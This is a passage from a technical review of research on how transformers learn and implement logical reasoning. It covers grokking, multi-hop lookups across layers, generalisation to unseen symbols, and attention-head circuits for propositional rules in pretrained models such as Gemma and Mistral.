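Rules with more conditions are harder for the shallow models, as we would expect if these models have to merge rules to save layers. The label-priority column, where the program chose the true letters first, shows that depth isn't the only limit. Eight layers are more than enough for five steps, but accuracy still drops sharply on problems sampled with a different method. Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers to discourage shortcuts, but the models probably still learned some.

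To see which method the eight-layer model used, Vompa and Tammet measured the layer at which the right answer could first be decoded. With one condition per rule, this was about layer $\log_2 \delta$ for most problems, where $\delta$ is the proof depth, so a proof of depth six took about three layers. With three conditions per rule, it was about layer $\delta$, so the same depth took about six. The same weights therefore seem to merge rules when merging takes little computation and to derive facts one by one when it takes more. The evidence comes only from decoding, and Vompa and Tammet present this explanation as an interpretation.

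As the number of layers increased from 8 to 128, direct answers came to match written chains on proofs of up to six steps, the longest in training, even on label-priority problems. Written chains still did better on longer proofs.

A model that derives one fact per layer should need six layers for a six-step proof, but the trained models needed far more to perform reliably. Vompa and Tammet describe the growth in layers as essentially exponential and have no full explanation for it. Perhaps the models learn a mixture of methods that is much less efficient than either of the clean algorithms. A trained model can therefore need far more layers in practice than a task requires in theory.

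### Symbols the model has never seen

Modus ponens works for any symbols, so a model that has learned it should be able to apply it to new ones. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten-layer models trained to write out proofs from Horn rules. The researchers drew the training symbols from a set of 150 to 9,600 tokens and kept 100 other tokens out of training.

The standard model did well with familiar symbols but failed when even one was new. It had learned never to write tokens that were unused in training, so it left the new symbol out of its proof or replaced it with a familiar one. In most of its errors, it answered "no" when the query did follow.

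A second problem appears when several symbols are new. These models use the same vector to represent a token in the input and to compute its logit in the output layer. During training, the vectors of unused tokens become nearly identical, so the model can hardly tell the new symbols apart.

Lazić and colleagues prove how this can happen under ordinary gradient descent. If neither token $i$ nor token $j$ is ever a correct answer, then one training step changes the distance between their vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$ as follows:

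$$\|W_j' - W_i'\| \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\|W_j - W_i\|$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength, $r$ is the maximum length of the final activation vector, and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns that these tokens never come next, $p$ approaches zero. Once $r^2p$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the factor is below 1 and the vectors move closer together. The proof can't be the whole explanation, since the experiments used a different optimiser and some similarity developed even without weight decay.

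Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies. One is a copying block, a set of extra attention heads that pick tokens from the text so far and add their original input vectors to the final activation. This lets the model write a symbol without passing it through every layer. Another is active forgetting, an existing technique that periodically resets all the token vectors to new random values, here every 100 steps. The model can't rely on what a vector used to mean, and the unused vectors have no time to collapse. Freezing the vectors at their initial random values also keeps them distinct.

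| Token vectors during training | Standard model | With the copying block |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails on new symbols | Handles one new symbol if training used 9,600 symbols; fails if all are new |
| Frozen | Generalises | Generalises with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset throughout | Generalises if training used enough symbols | Generalises |
| Reset for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises except with 150 training symbols |

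Some of the models that trained normally with the copying block could handle one new symbol early in training but later lost the ability. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can therefore apply rules more generally than the final one, and accuracy on familiar symbols does not reveal this decline.

These remedies aren't ready for general language models. Freezing the vectors made small models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, although the copying block slightly improved their predictions. The collapse also occurs outside toy models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on logic problems, it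 reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the reserved tokens.

A user who invents a name usually combines familiar tokens in a new way, so this collapse doesn't occur. However, Lazić and colleagues found that small models handled new names of the lengths seen in training but did worse on names one token longer, which they sometimes cut short.

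### What small models can prove

A working small model proves that a transformer can carry out a certain kind of deduction and that ordinary training can find the weights for it. Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model is a counterexample to the claim that transformers can only memorise examples or match surface statistics. Brinkmann and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their tree model, but warn that it doesn't show transformers have general reasoning abilities.

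It is much harder to infer what a large model does. The same small architecture can learn to apply rules, count letters or memorise answers, depending on its training data, and a large model's data is far more varied. The circuits also depend on the prompt format. The two-layer model can recognise the left-hand side of a rule by its position, which is impossible when people phrase rules in their own words. A large model also has many more heads and layers, so it could spread the computation across them or combine several methods.

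Vompa and Tammet's tests of open models with about 30 billion parameters show how large the gap can be. When these models had to answer directly, they did no better than guessing on label-priority problems of depth two or more, and their accuracy on rule-priority problems fell below 70 per cent beyond depth two. One of them, Qwen 3, scored above 90 per cent on both kinds when it wrote out its steps. These models have enough layers to chain a few rules internally, but their training evidently hadn't taught them to do so on problems like these. The comparison with the small models is uneven, because the small models had trained on about 1.4 million such problems, while the large ones saw a single example in the prompt.

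The small models are more useful as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can look in a pretrained model for components like those found in the small ones, such as heads that find a rule by its left-hand side or positions that store partial results, and then test them by intervention. Hong and colleagues examined both a three-layer model of their own and pretrained models, which allows a direct comparison.

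## From memorised answers to general rules

A model that has only memorised its training problems, as Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer model did, may still learn the general rule later. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as modular arithmetic and found that accuracy on new problems could rise sharply long after the networks had learned the training set almost perfectly. They called this grokking.

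Grokking is puzzling because the network already gives the right training answers, so hardly any errors are left to correct. Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. A network can produce the training answers with a memorising circuit, which stores each answer separately, or a general circuit, which works the answers out from a rule. The memorising circuit forms first. Once the training errors are close to zero, the main influence on the weights is weight decay, which keeps shrinking them. If the general circuit can give the same answers with smaller weights, training gradually shifts towards it, and accuracy on new problems rises.

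### Grokking with stored facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this account on questions that require combining stored facts. A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The prompt contains neither fact, so both have to come from the model's weights, whereas a logic problem gives the rules in the prompt.

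The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also built two-step questions from 38,000 of the facts, using some of the questions for training and others for testing. During training, the model saw the remaining 5 per cent of the facts, called isolated facts below, only on their own.

With 7.2 training questions per fact, the model had learned the training set by about step 14,000, but its accuracy on new questions had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. That accuracy approached 100 per cent after roughly fifty times as many steps. On questions built from isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

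Wang and colleagues examined checkpoints from different points in training with the logit lens and activation patching. In the finished circuit, the lower layers look up the first fact, so "Michelle" is readable at layer 5, and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. "Michelle" was already readable there when training accuracy levelled off. Patching that activation hardly affected the answer at first, but the effect grew as accuracy on new questions rose. The second lookup evidently developed later in training than the first.

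They compared the cost of the two circuits by counting stored facts. Let $A$ be the number of single facts and $\phi$ the number of two-step training questions per fact:

$$N_{\text{mem}} = A(1+\phi), \qquad N_{\text{gen}} \le 2A$$

The memorising circuit stores every fact and the answer to every two-step question. The general circuit stores the facts in the lower layers and, for the second lookup, another copy in the upper layers. With 38,000 facts and $\phi = 7.2$ two-step questions per fact, the memorising circuit stores 311,600 items and the general circuit stores at most 76,000. By this count, the general circuit stores fewer items whenever $\phi$ is above 1.

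The account predicts that a higher ratio of questions to facts and stronger weight decay will each speed up grokking, and that a bigger dataset with the same ratio will not. All three predictions held. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 per cent on new questions before it had finished learning the training set, so there was no delay. However, each fact could start only about 19 such questions, so this training set contained nearly all of them. The count is also only a stand-in for the size of the weights, which weight decay acts on.

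The need for a second copy explains the failure on isolated facts. Training never used these facts in a second step, so the upper layers did not learn to store them. Accuracy on these questions improved when the researchers made layers share weights, which supports the explanation. They also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. This model could look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, and after grokking it handled isolated facts as well.

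This obstacle probably matters less for logic problems. When the rules A → B and B → C are in the prompt, heads in any layer can read them, so the model doesn't need a second copy in its weights. The competition between circuits is more likely to apply to logic problems too. Lu and colleagues' network for adding one to a binary number also memorised first, and interchange accuracy stayed low when they trained it without weight decay.

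It's less clear how often grokking happens in ordinary pretraining. Pan and colleagues cite Abramov and colleagues, who found that natural text often contains too few combined facts per single fact to trigger grokking, and that adding synthetic ones can help. They also cite evidence that models grok different subjects at different times during large-scale pretraining, so a single date for when a model "learned to reason" could be misleading.

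### When the model starts using the intermediate step

Wang and colleagues' patching experiment counted any change in the answer as an effect. It showed that the activation mattered, but the activation might have carried something other than the intermediate entity. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a more specific test on nearly the same task, again with stored facts.

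Suppose Ann's teacher is Beth, and Carl's sister is Dora. The researchers run the model on a question about the birthplace of Ann's teacher and save the activation at "teacher". They then insert it at "sister" in a question about the employer of Carl's sister. If the activation represents Beth in a form that the model can reuse in other questions, the model should name Beth's employer, which answers neither original question. They called this method cross-query semantic patching. It worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation, and almost never while the model was still memorising.

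Ye and colleagues found three stages of learning. The model first memorised the training data, then answered new questions built from ordinary facts, and much later answered questions whose first step used an isolated fact. It never learned to use isolated facts in the second step. This fits the earlier result, because Wang and colleagues' hardest questions used only isolated facts.

The researchers could often decode the intermediate entity long before the model could use it. The table shows how often they succeeded, either directly from layer 5 or after inserting the activation into another question and running the remaining layers.

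| First fact, and method of decoding | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Isolated, direct | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary, after the remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Isolated, after the remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In stage 1, the model could not yet answer new two-step questions, although the entity could be decoded in over 90 per cent of cases with ordinary facts. Ye and colleagues argue that in stage 2, isolated facts were about as decodable as ordinary ones, even though the model could not yet use them. This holds for the second method, but with the first the gap was more than 17 percentage points.

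How the activations were arranged matched the accuracy better. Many questions lead to Beth, through different people and relations. Ye and colleagues collected the layer-5 activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ for ordinary facts leading to one entity and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction as their average $\bar h$:

$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i\cdot \bar h}{\|h_i\|\,\|\bar h\|}$$

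During memorisation, the activations for one entity were scattered, but they formed a cluster as accuracy on ordinary questions rose. The activations from isolated facts joined that cluster later, at about the time the model began to use those facts in the first step. A tight cluster would make the second lookup easier to learn, because the later layers could process Beth the same way whichever fact led to her.

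Ye and colleagues call clustering necessary but not sufficient. The claim that it isn't sufficient is well supported, because cohesion levelled off early while accuracy kept rising, both in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and in three-step questions. The evidence that clustering is necessary is mostly about timing. They didn't break up the clusters in a working model to see whether its answers got worse.

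Changes to the training data were more informative. The model still learned to answer new two-step questions when training contained no single facts, though it took longer. When the researchers kept certain facts out of the second step in training, the model failed on new questions that needed them there, even if it had seen those facts on their own or as first steps. Its performance on other questions didn't suffer. The third stage appeared when ordinary facts made up 80 per cent of the total, but not when they made up 50 or 30 per cent.

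Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated facts illusory. A left-to-right model computes the same activation for "Ann's teacher" whether or not the question continues, so learning the single fact also shapes the first step of the longer question. "Illusory" seems too strong, since the model does answer combinations it has never seen. But it hasn't learned a rule it can apply to any fact in any position, as logic requires.

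*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) studies a task closer to logic, because the prompt contains both premises along with distracting ones. Early in training, a three-layer transformer spread its predictions evenly across the possible answers. After a sharp transition, it looked up the intermediate entity and then used it to find the answer. The early behaviour resembles a shortcut more than memorisation, so models that learn logic late in training do not necessarily memorise answers first.

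### The cost of more steps

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the stored-facts task to three and four steps, as in "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations. They trained a twelve-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on every fact and varied the number of training questions. The table gives the smallest number they tried that produced more than 80 per cent accuracy on new questions.

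| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy rose sharply at the thresholds. For four-step questions, it went from 6.3 per cent with a million questions to 100 per cent with two million. The figure for two steps may be too high, because the researchers didn't try fewer questions.

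Yao and colleagues describe the growth in the number of training examples needed as exponential, which is plausible but based on only three data points. The share of possible questions the model needs to see halves with each extra step, so it isn't simply memorising a fixed fraction of them. But if it had learned one lookup that it could repeat, it shouldn't have needed ten times as many examples for each extra step. It seems to learn a separate lookup for each position in the chain, much as Wang and colleagues' model needed a second copy of its facts.

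To find out why longer questions required more training examples, the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of the four-step questions. The model then needed just 20,000 examples, although it still had to combine four facts. Longer questions therefore require more examples mostly because they have more possible combinations of relations.

This may not carry over to formulas. "Teacher" and "advisor" each stand for a different set of stored facts, whereas a rule such as A → B works the same way whatever letters it uses. A model that treats letters as interchangeable wouldn't have to learn every combination. The experiments on unseen symbols showed that ordinary training doesn't always produce such a model, so logic problems could still become harder to learn as they get longer, though probably for a different reason.

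With a curriculum that started with two-step questions, then added three-step and finally four-step ones, the model needed only 100,000 four-step questions instead of two million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the total was less than an eighth of the original. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little. The same group patched checkpoints throughout training and found that without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three steps appeared together at around training step 17,000. With the curriculum, the early lookups formed first and the later ones built on them.

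Depth mattered too. For a smaller dataset, the researchers fixed the number of training questions at a level that was enough for the twelve-layer model and then reduced the number of layers:

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each extra step took roughly one extra layer, and patching the twelve-layer model showed why. Changing the first intermediate person had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in deeper layers.

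Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ needed for $k$ steps, assuming that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ the width of the model and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The bound grows in proportion to $k$, but it is far too weak to explain the table. With 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the theorem wouldn't require a second layer until a question had more than a million steps. The experiments are much better evidence for the depth requirement than the proof.

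The layer-by-layer lookup matches what Vompa and Tammet inferred for rules with several conditions. Merging neighbouring steps would save layers, but it is much less practical here than with rules in a prompt, because the model would have to store a new set of facts for each pair of relations it merged, such as "teacher" and "advisor".

### A perfect training score without the rule

Models do not always find the general rule, even with long training, although grokking might suggest that they do. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample from transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. The task resembles chaining A → B and B → C, but the relation is an order rather than an implication.

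Each prompt used a random ranking of seven images, from A at the top to G at the bottom. It listed every neighbouring pair with the correct label and ended with a question about one pair. During training, the question was always about neighbours, so the answer was already in the prompt. After about 12,000 steps, the accuracy of a two-layer, attention-only transformer rose abruptly. It had learned to find the matching pair and copy its label, using a combination of previous-token and induction heads also found in other models.

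This circuit was nearly perfect on neighbouring pairs but failed on inner pairs further apart, such as D and F. The model did better than chance on A and C, but it can get this pair right without inferring the answer through B, because A is at the end of the order and is always the higher item in its pairs. Pairs with A or G are therefore poor tests of transitive inference.

Adding MLPs didn't help, so the failure wasn't simply due to a missing component. The same attention-only architecture learned to judge distant pairs when training included them. Longer training on neighbouring pairs alone might not help either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the memorising circuit was inefficient, so weight decay could push the model away from it. Matching and copying is already efficient and fits the training data, so weight decay may not have the same effect here.

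It would be unfair to call the model's answers illogical, though, because nothing in its training indicated that the relation was transitive. Many relations aren't. If A beats B at chess and B beats C, A may still lose to C. Geerts and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence about which solutions training favours, not about what the model can learn.

By contrast, when the seven images had the same order in every problem, the model stored that order in its weights and could judge distant pairs after training only on neighbouring ones. It did better the further apart the images were. Its activations placed the pairs along a line according to how far apart the items were in the order. If each item has a number on such a line, transitivity follows, because if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then A's is also larger than C's. Pretraining on linear regression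 problems in the prompt had a similar effect even when the order changed every time, and the resulting model had no induction circuit.

A number line represents an ordering well but implication badly. A → B and A → C imply nothing about how B and C are related, but a line would put one ahead of the other unless they shared a place. So the success of these models doesn't show that they could handle Horn rules. The failure of the copying circuit is more directly relevant to logic, because copying is also enough to answer one-rule logic questions. Only questions that need several rules, and whose answers can't be guessed from a letter's place at the end of a chain, would distinguish copying from combining rules.

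### Why the change is sudden and its timing varies

In Geerts and colleagues' model, the training loss stayed level and then fell. The abrupt rise therefore isn't grokking, in which accuracy on new problems rises after the training loss has settled. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that such jumps occur because the right attention pattern is hard to find.

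One study examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different initial weights at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some small models never learned to do it, and others learned at very different points in training. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size succeeded, and larger models tended to succeed earlier. The probability of the right token stayed low and then jumped. Because probability is continuous, the jump can't be caused by an all-or-nothing measure of accuracy. But the later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a jump that looks sudden could still take quite a lot of training.

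To test whether a change in attention explained the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that gave the right answer into the checkpoint before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model as it was. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The team chose these heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. Even so, the rest of the earlier model evidently needed little change to do the task. The researchers' other Pythia tasks were pattern completion and choosing the right name in a sentence, so the evidence covers copying and matching rather than logic.

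They also trained models on a task that does involve a logical operation. The input is a row of 16 random bits, and each output bit depends on a fixed choice of three of them:

$$y = x_a \oplus x_b \oplus x_c$$

Each output bit is 1 when an odd number of its three input bits are 1. A one-layer transformer had to learn which three bits to attend to for each output. Its loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time it learned another output bit. The order and timing of these drops varied between runs.

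The formula helps explain the plateaus. Finding two of the three relevant bits doesn't help the model predict the answer, because the third can still make the total odd or even, so a partly correct pattern earns little reward. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. Transformers don't try these choices one by one, but the counts fit the results. Intermediate cases were hardest, and with 32 input bits, models had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps unless the output depended on one bit or on all of them.

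A second task used cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on a small window of neighbouring cells. The model has to work out which of 256 update rules applies, so it must attend to the right cells throughout the sequence. With rows of 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + c\,B_{ij}\right)$$

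$B_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ is one of the relevant cells for position $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. With this bonus, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. Once the model attended to the relevant cells, it could learn the rest of the task quickly. This is strong causal evidence because the intervention changed the training itself, not only the output of a finished model.

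More attention heads also made learning faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find a useful pattern. That would help explain why larger Pythia models succeed earlier and more reliably.

If the same holds for logic, a model should take longer to learn chaining when prompts contain many irrelevant rules, even if the chains are the same length. The comparison isn't exact, because the relevant positions in the synthetic tasks are fixed in advance, while in a shuffled logic problem the model has to find the next rule by its content. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

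### A simpler description of the learning process

Experiments like these explain individual jumps but don't predict which circuit a given run will learn. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) try to make that problem manageable. They show mathematically that a handful of numbers, rather than millions of weights, can describe training on a broad class of tasks.

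In these tasks, the model predicts a token from short blocks of tokens in its prompt. One example is following a chain of pairs, from A to B and from B to C, which is close to chaining Horn rules with one condition each. The examples don't include evaluating a formula with "and", "or" and "not".

The theory relies on symmetry. If we rename all the tokens consistently, the task stays the same, so training has no reason to favour one name over another. A toy example shows how symmetry restricts learning. Take two weights with the loss

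$$L(a,b) = (a+b-1)^2$$

Gradient descent always changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. If they start out equal, they stay equal, so we can follow one number instead of two. The line $a=b$ is therefore called an invariant manifold.

For an attention-only transformer, the corresponding manifold has coordinates that correspond to simple operations in particular heads, such as "look at the previous position" and "find the same token". An induction circuit combines the first operation in an early layer with the second in a later one. Musat and colleagues study how these coordinates grow and compete during training to analyse when a model learns to use its prompt and when it relies on associations stored in its weights. When several circuits could solve the same task, the initial weights determined which one the model learned, and a small change near a boundary between outcomes could lead to a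 different circuit. This may explain why training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with different mechanisms.

The proof covers only training that starts on the manifold, but real models start from random weights. In the toy example, if $a$ starts 0.3 above $b$, it stays 0.3 above $b$ throughout training, so the line doesn't attract weights that start elsewhere. Musat and colleagues saw transformers move towards their manifold in experiments but did not prove that they must. The theory is a promising way to study how a model learns to follow chains, but it can't yet predict when a language model will learn logic during pretraining.

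## Propositional reasoning circuits in pretrained language models

Two research groups have looked for logic circuits in models pretrained on ordinary text. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues traced how individual attention heads process one kind of problem in three models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used a much wider range of formulas but described the computation more broadly, by layer and token type. Both groups studied fully trained models, so their results don't show when the circuits formed. Neither group studied syllogisms, but Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced a circuit for them in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024).

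### One problem and its first letter

Hong and colleagues' problems all resemble the one used earlier to illustrate patching. In that example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C. The expected answer is "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." Some problems have "and" instead of "or". If the rule's condition is false, the expected verdict is "undetermined", because the rule then leaves its conclusion open.

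The letters vary at random, but in the "or" problems the condition of the other rule (here D) is always true. Otherwise A might be the only true fact, and the model could choose it without using the question.

Mistral-7B wrote the correct proof for about 70 per cent of the "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B for about 83 per cent. Both did worse with "and", so Hong and colleagues analyzed them only on "or". Gemma-2-27B scored 86 per cent with both operators, although the researchers call its accuracy nearly perfect in an appendix. Mistral made most of its errors on the harder rule, scoring 96 per cent on questions about E and 70 per cent on questions about C. When a model got an "or" problem wrong, the first letter it wrote was always wrong, for example B in place of A. This is another reason to study the model just before it writes that letter.

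### Four groups of heads

In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found 13 attention heads that mattered for predicting the first letter and sorted them into four groups. The table gives the attention of one representative head from each group. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model predicts the first letter at the colon.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Where the head attends in the example | Share of attention |
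|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | 19–23 | From the C in the question to the end of "A or B implies C" | Over 85% |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 20–24 | From the colon to the C in the question | About 50% |
| Fact-processing | 4 | 24–26 | From the colon to "A is true" | About 60% |
| Decision | 2 | 28–30 | From the colon to the letter A | About 80% |

These shares exclude attention to the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The figure for the decision head covers only problems the model got right.

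When the model reaches the C in the question, a rule-locating head attends to the C at the end of the first rule. That C comes after A, "or" and B, so its position can hold information about the whole rule. The head copies this information to the question. A rule-moving head then copies it to the colon. This second head attends to the same place whatever the question is, and only the information it copies changes. Patching supports this, because replacing the head's value had a large effect while replacing its query or key did not.

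At the colon, the fact-processing heads use this information to attend mainly to the fact "A is true". The decision head then attends mostly to the letter A, and the model writes it. To continue the proof, the model has to write the rule "A or B implies C", and it reuses the rule-locating and decision heads to do so.

Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer, has the same four groups of attention heads. Its clearest rule-locating head gives 93 per cent of its attention to the right letter. However, the groups are less separate than their names suggest, and one of Mistral's heads belongs to two of them. In Gemma-2-9B, the earliest rule-moving head is in layer 20, before three of the four rule-locating heads, so it can't be passing on information from those three.

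### How good the evidence is

Hong and colleagues checked these roles by intervening on the heads. To test the rule-locating heads, they swapped the positions of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and copied only the heads' keys from the swapped prompt into the original. If a head finds the rule by matching keys, the swapped keys should make it attend to "D implies E" instead. The patch weakened the right answer, and in Mistral the effect was strongest at the rule-locating heads. In Gemma-2-9B, three of the four most important keys belonged to rule-locating heads, but the fourth belonged to a head in layer 17 that isn't among the 13 heads.

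The sufficiency test described earlier, which froze every head outside Gemma-2-9B's circuit, gave a similar result for Mistral's circuit. The researchers then repeated the test with one group of the circuit's heads also frozen. A score of 1 means the normal preference for the right answer, and −1 means an equally strong preference for the other answer.

| Heads working normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
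|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Each group is clearly necessary for this result. But the logit difference compares A with D, so the test measures whether the model answers from the right rule. It doesn't measure whether the model chooses correctly between A (true) and B (false), which is the choice it tends to get wrong.

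In another experiment on this choice, Hong and colleagues made A false and B true, so that the proof should start with B, and patched activations between the two versions. In Mistral, patching the keys at the facts had a clear effect at only one group of four heads, which includes two of the fact-processing heads. The score was 0.34, where 1 would be a complete change of preference. Patching the decision heads' keys had little effect, but patching the query of one decision head scored about 0.28. This suggests that the decision heads attend to whichever letter the earlier heads have indicated, rather than reading the truth values themselves.

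These effects are fairly small, and the result in Gemma-2-9B was less clear because only two of the four most important keys belong to fact-processing heads, and a head in layer 27, outside the 13, also had a large effect. Nobody has yet found a set of heads that is sufficient for choosing A over B. So there is strong evidence for how these models find the right rule, but much weaker evidence for how they use the facts.

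### Heads for "and" and "or"

When A is true and B is false, the proof should start with A if the rule joins them with "or", because one true condition is enough to establish C. If the rule uses "and", the proof should start with B, because one false condition is enough to leave C undetermined. Hong and colleagues used pairs of problems that differ in this word, and so in the correct first letter, to look for heads in Gemma-2-27B that respond to the operator.

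In the larger model, two heads in layer 23 attend to the queried rule, particularly its "and" or "or". Path patching showed that these heads influence the decision heads directly. Two earlier heads, in layers 20 and 22, also attend to the operator and pass information to the pair in layer 23. The larger model otherwise has the same four groups of heads as the 9-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, nearly all of the fact-processing heads' influence on the output goes through the decision heads, while in the larger model some fact-processing heads affect the output without going through them.

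Hong and colleagues present the operator heads as an addition that probably helps the larger model write more accurate proofs. However, they analyzed the smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, only on "or" problems, in which the operator never changes, so it may have such heads too. If it does, its lower accuracy with "and" could mean that they work less well. The researchers also lacked the computing power to study the larger model as thoroughly as the smaller one.

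### When the work begins

Hong and colleagues describe all three pretrained models as lazy, meaning that they do little with the rules and facts until they have read the question. The alternative would be to work out both C and E in advance and then look up whichever the question asks for.

Hong and colleagues' main search couldn't have detected this alternative, because patching between prompts that differ only in the question always gives a score of zero before the question. They deliberately restricted the circuit to heads that respond to the question, and they say the search may leave out considerable processing in earlier layers. The patched keys also show that some information about truth values is already stored at the facts when the later heads attend to them. We can conclude that the model selects a rule and a fact after reading the question, but it may already have done some inference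 by then.

A better test would be to probe for C's truth value at the end of the facts, before the question begins. If a probe could decode the value there, researchers could swap it for the opposite value and see whether the answer changed.

### A three-layer model with a different method

For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on a longer version of the task. In one example, the rules are K → D, V → E, (D or E) → A, P → T and T → S. K and P are true, V is false, and the question is whether A is true, so the proof starts with K. The smallest model to reach 100 per cent accuracy had three layers with three heads each.

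This model switches between two modes depending on the question. If the question is about the plain chain from P to S, layer 2 has already identified the starting letter by the time the model processes the question, and a probe can read it with over 97 per cent accuracy. Layer 3 then mostly copies the letter to the position where the answer begins. If the question is about the chain with an operator, layer 3 instead attends to the rules and facts.

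The researchers identified the signal that switches modes by averaging layer 2's attention output over 1,000 plain-chain questions. When they subtracted this average on other plain-chain questions, the model consistently gave the first letter for the operator chain. When they added it on operator-chain questions, over 95 per cent of layer 3's attention moved to the question. The model still failed to give the plain chain's first letter in more than 90 per cent of cases, so the signal evidently sets the mode without supplying the answer.

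For the operator chain, layers 1 and 2 narrow the options according to the operator. A probe at the answer position predicted a letter that was true if the operator was "or" and false if it was "and". Two heads in layer 3 then supply the letters that start the operator chain. In the example, the true facts are K and P and the chain's starting letters are K and V, so the answer is K, the only letter in both pairs. Hong and colleagues think layer 3 does this matching but haven't fully confirmed it.

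They tested whether layer 3 relies on the operator information from layer 2. Replacing layer 2's activation at the answer position with one from a prompt with the opposite operator lowered accuracy from 100 to 71 per cent. This effect is bigger than it seems, because even a patch that completely reversed the operator would be expected to lower accuracy only to about 50 per cent. The truth values are random, so in about half the problems both starting facts are true or both are false, and either letter is then acceptable with either operator.

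The small model seems to sort the facts by truth value before identifying which ones are relevant, whereas the pretrained models find the relevant rule first and then process its facts. The small model also uses the same layers for several steps at once. Training on the logic task alone therefore produced a method that works but would have been a poor guide to how the pretrained models answer the same kind of question.

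### Eleven kinds of formula

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called PropLogic-MI. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not", and the model must immediately answer "True" or "False". In two-hop problems, the model must first work out the value of a new letter, such as C = A and B, and then use C in a second expression.

The formulas fall into 11 categories named after laws of logic. The prompt above belongs to De Morgan's laws, one of which is that "not (P and Q)" is equivalent to "(not P) or (not Q)". Despite these names, the model only has to evaluate the formula, not know or apply the law. Hong and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to choose the right one of two rules and write a proof.

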